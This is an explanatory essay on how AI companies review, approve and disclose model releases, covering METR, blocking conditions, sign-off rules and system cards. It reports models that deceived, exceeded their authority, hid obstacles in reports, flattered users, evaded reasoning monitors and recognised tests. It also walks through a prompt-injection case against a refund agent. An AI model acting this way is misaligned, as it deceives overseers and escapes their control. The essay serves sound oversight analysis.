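Giving a reviewer more access doesn't always let the public check more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, and METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement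 where experts could most easily disagree.

METR does at least disclose how much the redactions matter, and sometimes they matter little. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that nothing the companies had redacted was important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

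METR's record is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. Besides METR's criticisms in October, its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on that risk. But being willing to criticise Anthropic doesn't give METR authority over it. Anthropic chose to give METR this access, and METR can't make it act on a bad review.

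### The danger of arguing backwards

A developer usually writes a safety case when it has a finished model and hopes to sell it, so the writers know which conclusion their employer would prefer. They can leave out awkward evidence without writing anything false. Greenblatt, the researcher who doubted Astra's good results, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues connect this objection with an old worry in safety engineering about "paper safety", in which the document only confirms a decision already made. They think a case built from the start of development is less likely to do this, since the evidence can still change the design.

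Clymer's 2024 group suggested that reviewers also consider a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, noting that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases and that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. An organised opponent could still be useful for AI, where so much depends on interpreting ambiguous behaviour. But the opponent would need the same evidence as the developer and enough time to use it. With only the developer's report, it could find flaws in the argument but couldn't run the experiment that would show how much they matter.

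An easier remedy is to judge the reasoning separately from the conclusion. In its May review, METR gave separate ratings for rigour, the adequacy of the information and agreement with each claim. This makes it harder for a company to present reviewers' agreement that the risk is low as an endorsement of its methods.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, so checking them is premature. Cotra says outside investigators should instead form their own hypotheses about the risk, look for evidence in many ways and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then try the same methods, independent scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators do good work.

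This would address the advocacy problem more directly than another layer of review, because the developer would no longer choose all the questions. It would be hard to do fully while companies can redact the most informative evidence, and Cotra accepts that perfect transparency isn't possible. Somebody also still has to work out whether the published evidence, taken together, supports a launch. At Fernhill, the restoration results and the clinics' account permissions could both have been public for months without anyone connecting them. The reviewer checked the permissions because Fernhill had written down its assumption that the backups would survive.

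## Who decides, by what rule, and when releases were refused

Fernhill's reviewer found that the agent could delete the clinics' backups, but a reviewer doesn't decide whether to sell the agent. Selling it requires sign-off, the recorded approval of someone with authority to accept the residual risk. That person needs a rule for turning mixed results into a decision, because a new model is often better than the old one at some things and worse at others.

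### Averages, bars and blocking conditions

Suppose Fernhill has trained a new version of the agent and compares it with the one on sale.

| | Tasks completed | Accurate reports of its work | Stayed within its permissions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 78% | 92% | 99% | 89.7% |
| New version | 96% | 94% | 95% | 95.0% |

The new version has a clearly better average, but it exceeds its permissions five times as often. Completing more tasks would not make up for a clinic losing its files. Fernhill could give permissions more weight in the average, but gains elsewhere could still offset some extra violations.

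A fixed bar avoids this trade. Fernhill sets a minimum score for each test before it sees the results, for example 98 per cent for staying within permissions, and the new version fails. But a model can clear a bar by luck. If an agent exceeded its permissions in 3 of 200 runs, it would score 98.5 per cent and pass, although its true violation rate could be as high as 4.3 per cent. Fernhill would do better to require the lower end of the score's confidence interval to clear the bar. Even then, a model could pass with a problem nobody thought to test for.

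A blocking condition stops a launch however good the other results are. It can be a score that misses its bar, a finding without a score, such as the discovery that the agent can delete backups, or an important question that nobody has answered. The drawback is that these conditions can also block safe systems. If Fernhill had 20 independent conditions, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a safe system, it would block 64 per cent of safe systems. It therefore makes sense to keep blocking conditions for harms that are severe or hard to reverse.

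### The refund agent

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) sets out a decision method built on blocking conditions. It has no overall score, so a good result in one area can't make up for a bad one elsewhere. Each claim about a system gets a status, such as "supported", "refuted" or "unresolved", and eight rules determine what the developer may do. The possible decisions are to deploy the system, restrict it to stated conditions, escalate the decision to a higher authority, fix and retest the system, or stop.

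Srivastava illustrates this with an imaginary customer-support agent that can issue refunds up to a limit, after someone approves them. The main danger is that a document the agent retrieves could contain hidden instructions to refund more. The agent might then try to issue an excessive refund while sending the customer a sensible reply, so a test that graded only the reply would miss the problem.

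| Claim | First tests | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| A retrieved note can't override the refund policy | Refuted: 3 of 20 notes led to an over-limit refund request | Notes still led to such requests |
| A check on the server rejects over-limit refunds, with a failure rate of at most 10% | Unresolved: 0 of 25 forced refunds went through, so the upper limit is 13.7% | Supported: 0 of 60 went through, so the upper limit is 6.0% |
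| No unauthorised refund is ever completed | Unresolved: no evidence from realistic use | Still unresolved |

The 25 clean attempts weren't enough because the upper limit on the failure rate was still above 10 per cent. Srivastava uses a two-sided interval, which gives a somewhat higher limit than the rule of three. On that calculation, the developer would have needed at least 36 clean attempts. The team had also tested its own work, and nobody had tested how quickly staff would notice a bad refund. After these tests, the agent may run only in a sandbox, an isolated test environment where it can't move real money.

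The developer then adds a separate authorisation service that the model can't influence, and an independent reviewer repeats the tests. The attack still fools the model, but none of the 60 forced refunds goes through. In another 60 attempts, the agent never discloses one customer's data to another. Staff intervene in time in all ten practice emergencies.

Srivastava's rules still block full deployment, because they forbid it while an absolute prohibition is unresolved and nobody has realistic evidence that unauthorised refunds never happen. On a strict reading, the refuted claim about notes also blocks it, since the repair contained the weakness without removing it. The developer may run only a pilot, on 5 per cent of support tickets for 30 days, with human approval still in place. A completed over-limit refund, a failed drill or a new version of the model, its tools or the authorisation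 service would invalidate the approval for the pilot.

Suppose 10,000 tickets arrive in those 30 days, and 100 of them would make the agent attempt an over-limit refund. At the 6 per cent upper limit, about 6 of those refunds would go through with full deployment and 0.3 in the pilot, which handles 5 per cent of the traffic. The pilot reduces the number of losses, but each attack that reaches the agent is as likely to succeed as before. The rules therefore require a tested control that blocks the route to serious harm, even when the share of traffic is small.

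Srivastava invented all of the example's figures and has not tested whether the method leads to better decisions. A rule can stop managers from trading away the absolute prohibition, but it doesn't settle how many clean weeks would count as evidence that the prohibition holds. The person who signs has to make that hard judgement, because no pilot can prove that something never happens.

### Who signs off at the three companies

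OpenAI's standard for release is a judgement. Under its Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, a model at the High level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. A model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The framework doesn't set a score or probability for deciding when the risk is low enough.

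OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. It considers what the model can do, how it could cause harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk already exists because other companies have released similar models. A rival's release can therefore change the recommendation even if OpenAI's own system stays the same. If the rival's model is equally capable and has weak safeguards, OpenAI's model adds less to the total danger, and the group may accept safeguards it considered insufficient a month earlier.

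The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. The advisory group can object, but only the board and its Safety and Security Committee can overrule the chief executive. The committee also oversees the decision process. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if the company's rules would otherwise allow it.

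GPT-6 Astra shows how much judgement this standard involves. Two days before the launch, OpenAI announced that the safeguards met the standard. On launch day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed Astra's reduced monitorability alongside its better alignment results. OpenAI had therefore accepted a known regression after weighing it against other evidence. By contrast, Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

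Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the company's safety policy. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, set out this arrangement. The two executives share their decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. The board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. The third version added outside review of some risk reports, but the reviewers can't block a launch.

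The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case review before the external launch of a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. An internal governance body must find the case adequate. The February 2025 version named some of these bodies, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. The framework is less clear about who could overrule a council that approved a weak case.

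Employees at all three companies can object to a launch, but their objections don't stop it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects safety staff from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report. These protections help concerns reach someone with the power to act, but don't require that person to agree.

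### Accepting risk under the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes the same judgement more structured. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its chapter on safety and security covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models.

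For each of these risks, a company must define in advance what it will accept. It normally does this with measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its models haven't yet reached. It must then decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must allow for uncertainty in the tests, changes in the sources of risk, and safeguards working less well than expected.

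A safety margin can reverse a launch decision. Fernhill estimated that its protected model would add 1.4 successful ransomware attacks a year, or 6 if every gang kept trying for half a year. If Fernhill's limit is 2 attacks a year, the model passes on the first estimate. But it fails if the margin has to cover uncertainty about how long gangs persist, and Fernhill then needs better safeguards or better evidence.

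Under the Code, a company may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take appropriate measures, such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, and then assess the risks again. The Code also requires companies to separate the people responsible for a risk from those who monitor it and those who check the process, so a product manager shouldn't be the only judge of the product.

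Companies still choose their own tiers and criteria, so they could interpret "acceptable" as loosely as "sufficiently minimize". The main difference is that they must justify their choices to a regulator. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2026, including with fines.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare their reactions. But some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

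OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, and users soon noticed that the model was flattering them and endorsing bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, that it had trusted positive signals from users over its testers' impressions, and called this the wrong decision. None of its launch tests had measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice.

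More A/B testing probably wouldn't have helped. People often like flattery, at least at first, so the test favored the sycophancy that OpenAI needed to detect. The training had a similar weakness, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

A vague objection from testers can be worth acting on even if it proves little. Suppose 5 per cent of updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of the faulty ones and 20 per cent of the sound ones. If they are uneasy about an update, OpenAI should raise its estimate of a serious fault from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. That risk would easily justify a week of further tests on a product with hundreds of millions of users, though it wouldn't justify abandoning the update.

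Formal rules might not have caught the problem either. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, and few people would have counted flattery as severe beforehand. Srivastava's rule about unresolved claims works only if somebody has listed the harm and judged it serious. OpenAI promised a broader remedy: it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

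### GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision that fits that promise. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story in Japan Today, the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

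Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that GPT-6.1 Astra had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to go beyond what it was supposed to do when pursuing a task. The Associated Press described OpenAI's decision as a delay, while Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had scrapped the release. OpenAI's next release in the Astra line was GPT-6.2, so the decision amounted to a cancellation.

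The combination of faults matters more than either fault alone. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in 1 task out of 1,000 and hides this in a tenth of those cases. That would be one hidden violation in every 10,000 tasks. If the next version exceeds its authority twice as often and hides it in three-tenths of those cases, the rate would rise to six in 10,000. Each change looks small in its own test, but together they multiply the harm that goes unrepaired because nobody knows about it.

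Several academics welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli also pointed out that the information released so far didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Outsiders couldn't tell from the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was or how far short the model had fallen.

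The circumstances make it hard to know how strict OpenAI would be at another time. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. The day after the announcement, OpenAI was due to hold its developer conference and send its president to a White House meeting on AI. Releasing a model known to overstep its authority would have been unusually embarrassing that week. The refusal also cost OpenAI less because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

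If the alignment results were as OpenAI described them, holding the model back was right whatever the company's motives. But those incentives make the decision weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model when it had no good alternative to sell and nobody was watching.

### Why GPT-6.2 went ahead

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, seven weeks after it held back GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the regressions that OpenAI disclosed:

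- Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported on their work.
- Both had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.
- GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness.
- GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

It was also the first model OpenAI had released publicly at the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

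OpenAI's public reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 included deception, yet it then released a model that was more likely than its predecessor to give users an incomplete account of its work. Unauthorised action most plausibly explains the different decisions. GPT-6.1 had become more inclined to exceed its authority, while both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that involved working as an agent. In the example of hidden violations, a model that only became less candid would produce three hidden violations in every 10,000 tasks, while one that also became more inclined to exceed its authority would produce six.

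The deception may also have differed in severity. Leaving a failed step out of a progress report is bad, but inventing a false account to cover up a break-in is much worse. OpenAI's public statement about GPT-6.1 didn't describe the model's deception in enough detail to compare the two cases, so the two decisions could reflect one consistent standard or one that loosened between them.

The benefits of release were clearer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the models as better at professional work, coding and computer use, at a lower cost. These are good reasons to want the product, but under a rule with blocking conditions they can't make up for a failed safety test, so OpenAI's case for safety has to rest on the test results and the added safeguards.

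One safeguard did change because of an outside test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that ran without the separate biological filters. This variant rarely refused requests from a test about evading screening, although earlier models had refused them under similar conditions. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new variant that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had already refused them all, so the gap wouldn't have helped a user of the finished product. The fix restored a second layer of protection in case the filters failed.

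This is how a launch review should work, but the schedule was tight. SecureBio got access on 26 October, delivered its first findings on 30 October and received the updated versions on 6 November. It submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before launch. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford had warned, in commenting on GPT-6.1, that training a model to do better on the test that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the problem's cause.

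Mowshowitz objects to OpenAI's use of GPT-6 Astra as a baseline. He argues that GPT-6 Astra was already badly aligned, and that a similar score means OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. Arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and it goes from suspecting one in 50 per cent of runs to 60 per cent. If its measured rate of misbehaviour stays the same, its rate in the runs where it doesn't suspect a test has risen by a quarter. Nobody knows whether GPT-6.2 behaves like this, so the calculation is a reason for caution, not an estimate.

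Comparing each model only with the last one also lets small regressions add up. If a company accepts a 10 per cent rise in some failure rate with each release, the rate will nearly double after seven releases, even though the company never approved a large regression. A limit that stays fixed across releases would prevent this.

### Anthropic's pause on general releases

Anthropic also held back releases that autumn, for a different reason. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that it had recently paused general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause had delayed some launches. Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while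 it continued testing and strengthened monitoring.

OpenAI had refused to release GPT-6.1 because of how the model itself behaved, so it needed a different model. Anthropic's problem was with the filters around its models. It could improve the filters and release the same weights later, or offer the models to vetted users in the meantime, as it had done with Mythos Preview.

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also announces a six-week delay, separate from the pause on general releases. The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage of training, for Anthropic's next model, which the company postponed until at least January. Johnson, however, describes the six weeks as a delay to a public launch. The pause on general releases depends on the quality of the classifiers, not on a date.

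This kind of condition is better than a fixed delay, because six weeks might pass without any improvement in the classifiers. But outsiders can check whether Anthropic has met the condition only if they know the standard. In the passage that announced the pause, Amodei did not say how many attacks the classifiers must stop or how many false alarms they may cause. If Anthropic resumes its releases in the new year, the public will need those figures to tell whether the classifiers improved or the company just stopped waiting.

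### Companies as their own judges

Jackson thinks OpenAI deserves credit for dropping GPT-6.1, but worries that the choice was OpenAI's to make. Jackson does not think a private company should be responsible for deciding whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The academics quoted by the Science Media Centre made similar points. Barez wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make these decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for enforceable rules led by governments, and was sceptical of companies that talk about slowing down.

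The company that approves a release also earns the revenue from it, chooses most of the tests and writes the rule. It can also change the rule. In the best-known example, version 3.0 of its scaling policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional 2023 promise to pause whenever safeguards weren't ready. It instead said it would delay development if it believed both that it was well ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under that rule, a company in a close race could judge a model dangerous and still go ahead.

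In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

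Anthropic makes a serious counterargument that if only careful companies pause, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose influence over the rest of the industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* in February that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that the public would learn more from its new risk reports than from the old thresholds.

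The argument is stronger for training than for releasing a particular product, because a company can hold a model back from sale and keep doing research with it. It is also too easy to apply, since there will nearly always be a competitor with worse safeguards. A fixed promise to pause was supposed to provide a clear point of alarm. Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft of the new policy, told *Time* he was concerned that danger could rise gradually without any such point.

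Anthropic has since behaved better than the critics might have predicted. It kept Mythos Preview off general sale in April although its policy didn't require this, and in November it paused general releases altogether. These decisions show that a company can be stricter than its written rules. But outsiders still can't tell how often Anthropic goes ahead with a launch that its 2023 policy would have stopped, because such a launch looks like any other to them.

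Amodei accepts that voluntary restraint isn't enough. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limits on computing power for AI research, but is more enthusiastic about blocking the training and release of new models until matching safeguards exist. Amodei suggests that a new law could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is needed. Sam Altman of OpenAI has also called for a slowdown. A government body with this power would need staff who could interpret the evidence, and a better procedure than the one used for the export order that shut down Fable 5 for everyone without explaining the government's concern.

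Until such a body exists, the law does little to stop companies from loosening their own rules. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer that breaks its published safety framework, but a developer that changes its framework has only to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could make such changes less suspicious by applying a looser rule only to models it hasn't yet started to test. Anthropic's May 2025 change would then not have applied to Claude Opus 4, and xAI would still have had to judge Grok 4 against the draft thresholds it dropped just after the model exceeded them.

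## Telling the public what was found and what remains unknown

Outsiders can tell that a company launched a model despite a bad result only if the company publishes that result. Few will see a safety case or the minutes of a sign-off meeting. Most see the system card and the launch announcement, and a customer may see only a one-line warning in the product.

### What a useful limitation contains

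Suppose Fernhill puts this in the system card for its maintenance agent:

> The agent may occasionally delete files in error. Users should take appropriate precautions.

Nobody could prove this false, and no clinic could act on it. "Occasionally" might mean once a week or once in ten years, and a clinic can't tell which precautions are appropriate. Fernhill's staff know much more than this, so they could write:

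> We tested version 2.1 of the agent, with its default permissions, on 30,000 simulated maintenance tasks. It did not wrongly delete any patient records, but the rate of wrongful deletion could still be as high as 1 in 10,000 tasks. We did not test it with every records program that clinics use. If the agent's account can also delete your backups, a mistake could be permanent. We therefore sell the agent only to clinics that keep their backups under a separate account. We ask you to check this before you switch the agent on, and again whenever you change your backup system.

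The second version identifies the agent version and settings tested, the result with its uncertainty, what Fernhill left out of the test, the effect on a user, and the condition that deals with the problem. A clinic can use these details to estimate its own risk. If it gives the agent 1,000 tasks a month, it could lose a record about once every ten months at the upper limit. The clinic also knows what would make that loss permanent.

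Published limitations often include only some of these parts. In the summary of the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic discloses "some regressions" in how the model responds to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. It adds that updates to the system prompt (the standing instructions) in its own app, claude.ai, had largely dealt with them. This admission is frank and names the safeguard. But a company that builds a counselling app on Anthropic's API writes its own instructions, so it wouldn't get the fix automatically. The summary doesn't mention this, though it is what that company most needs to know and would take only one more sentence to say.

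The card is better at identifying which version of the model was tested. Anthropic says the results come from the final snapshot unless otherwise specified, and notes whether each test used Fable 5, with its safeguards, or Mythos 5, without them. A reader who confused the two would badly misjudge what the public can get the model to do.

*STREAM* (2025) is a detailed standard for what developers should report about their chemical and biological evaluations. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, so that outsiders could judge how rigorous a test was, which they can't do from a score alone.

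### Scores that readers can and can't check

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra contains a good example of a score that readers can check. HealthBench Professional tests how well a model helps clinicians, and its graders tend to reward long answers. OpenAI therefore subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra scored 68.2 before the adjustment, with answers averaging 3,185 characters, so the penalty is about 3.5 points and the final score is 64.7. Readers can use these figures to confirm the result, or to apply a larger penalty if they think this one is too small.

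OpenAI gave much less detail about its internal test of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the card doesn't even give the number of test items. The precision of the reported rate depends heavily on that number. OpenAI's launch post put Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2 per cent. If the test had 500 independent questions, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 2.6 to 6.4 per cent. With 5,000, it would run from about 3.7 to 4.8 per cent.

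The rate also changed on launch day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that Astra's rate had fallen from 4.2 to 2 per cent by late afternoon. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent at the same time. By the next evening, both had returned to their original values. Sol hallucinated 2.9 times as often as Astra on the original figures and 4.7 times as often on the temporary ones.

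Other numbers changed too. OpenAI raised Sol's score on its internal version of ExploitBench from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent, then considered undoing the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. Some of the changes favoured Astra, but others improved the scores of Anthropic's models. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, supporting software and run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimate.

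That explanation is plausible. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes either, because test setups often change in the last days before a launch. Chen wants companies to report what changed about a test whenever they revise a score. Without such a report, readers could learn of the revision only through the Internet Archive, and they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had fixed a mistake or picked a better run.

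### Corrections after release

System cards handle this better when they include a change log. OpenAI's log for Astra records three sets of edits in September that affect how the original results should be interpreted.

On 9 September, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also renamed its measure of metagaming "verbalized metagaming", to stress that the measure counts only what the model writes down, and removed a chart that it thought might confuse people. These edits changed what a careful reader should conclude from the tests, even where the scores stayed the same. Anyone who read only the original version would have missed them.

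On 22 September, OpenAI corrected the scores from Astra's misconfigured health tests and explained the mistake, but it left the old scores out of both the log and the corrected table. Astra's corrected lead over Sol on HealthBench Professional is 4.2 points, and readers can't tell from the card whether the mistake had made that lead look larger or smaller. A clinic that chose Astra because of the first figure would want to know that. OpenAI handled its updated alignment tests better, by putting Astra's new results in an appendix where readers can compare them with the old ones.

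Anthropic's most important correction to the Fable 5 card was to the summary's rating of alignment risk. At launch on 9 June, Anthropic wrote in the summary that its overall assessment "remains that risk is low", but rated the risk "very low" in the detailed section on alignment. Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June and recorded both the old wording and the new in its log.

The mistake made the model sound riskier than Anthropic believed, so it wasn't self-serving, but it could still mislead readers. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in February, so someone who read only the June summary might have thought that it had quietly raised its estimate. When Anthropic did raise it to "low" in August, the same reader would have seen no change. Anthropic (2026) avoided this confusion in the card for the next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, by stating that the risk was now "low rather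 than very low" and attributing the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The log for Fable 5 also includes a correction to a description that didn't change a score. Anthropic had described a change to the grading of a test called BenchCAD, but the published scores came from runs that didn't yet include it. Without the correction, another lab trying to reproduce the result would have used the wrong grading and might have blamed the model for the difference in scores.

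### Missing and late documents

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get a separate system card. The following month OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT and published some of its safety results on a new web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub.

OpenAI's reason has some merit for catastrophic risks. If a company has already released a more capable model with adequate safeguards, a weaker one probably adds little danger. But a weaker model can still behave worse, and customers need to know about its ordinary faults. Soon after GPT-4.1's release, the AI researcher Owain Evans reported that, after fine-tuning on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o did after the same training.

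Other documents have come late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 as an experimental model, and published its model card about three weeks later. Calling a release experimental doesn't reduce the risk to people who use the model before its card is published, when a warning would help them most.

The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro was about what counts as a separate system. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published that day, covers GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Mahajan and a co-author argued that Pro was probably the best system in the world for several kinds of work relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research, and that they could find no public safety tests of it. They had become suspicious by accident, after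 they spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking and noticed how much better Pro did.

A commenter then pointed out that the Pro systems probably use the same weights as the ordinary ones, with extra software that runs several lines of reasoning and picks the best. Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post, acknowledged that others had raised the issue as far back as o3-pro, and stood by their recommendations.

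OpenAI had explained its position in earlier releases. The o3-pro announcement referred readers to the o3 card because the underlying model was the same. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI called the ordinary model's results "strong proxies" for Pro's, but it still tested Pro separately in biology, where the ordinary model was already near the High threshold and extra computing might matter. A month after the dispute, OpenAI repeated this position in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), saying that it tests Pro separately when it judges that the setting could materially change the risk.

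This is a sensible policy, but whether it is sound depends on how close the ordinary model is to a threshold. Suppose a model solves a hard task in 20 per cent of attempts. A system that makes ten independent attempts and can recognise a correct one will solve it 89 per cent of the time. If a threshold lies between those two rates, the ordinary model's score is a poor guide to whether the system crosses it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI already applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, so any extra ability in Pro would have required stronger safeguards only if the system reached Critical. Mahajan and the co-author themselves thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk.

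OpenAI could have prevented most of the dispute by adding a short paragraph to the system card explaining which results it thought carried over to Pro and why. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had made this point about o3-pro, arguing that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters, and that if OpenAI skips a full assessment because the results would be similar, it should say so.

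### How complete the documents are

The best-known measure of disclosure across the industry is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it discloses where its training data came from, how it tested for risks and how people use its model. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, partly because companies disclosed new information in reports that the researchers had begun requesting. In 2025 the average fell to 40. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

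The fall is probably not all due to companies becoming more secretive, because the researchers also changed some indicators in 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The index also measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true or useful, so Anthropic's mistaken "low" would have earned as much credit as the corrected "very low".

*What's Documented in AI?* (Liang and colleagues, 2024) covers far more models in less depth, sorting the contents of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face by topic. About three-quarters had something on training, but fewer than one in five had a section on limitations, and even fewer reported an evaluation. This suggests that people who write these cards find it much easier to describe what they built than how it fails. Most of the models come from individuals and small teams, so the result doesn't show how frontier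 companies behave.

Developers of AI agents also publish little about safety testing. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues examined public documents for 30 widely used agents and asked their developers for corrections. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card. Many of the others run on a model that has a card, but customers can't learn from it what the agent will do with its particular tools and permissions.

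### What the law requires

California and the European Union already require some disclosure from frontier developers, and New York will soon join them.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary way to comply with AI Act duties that the Commission can now enforce |
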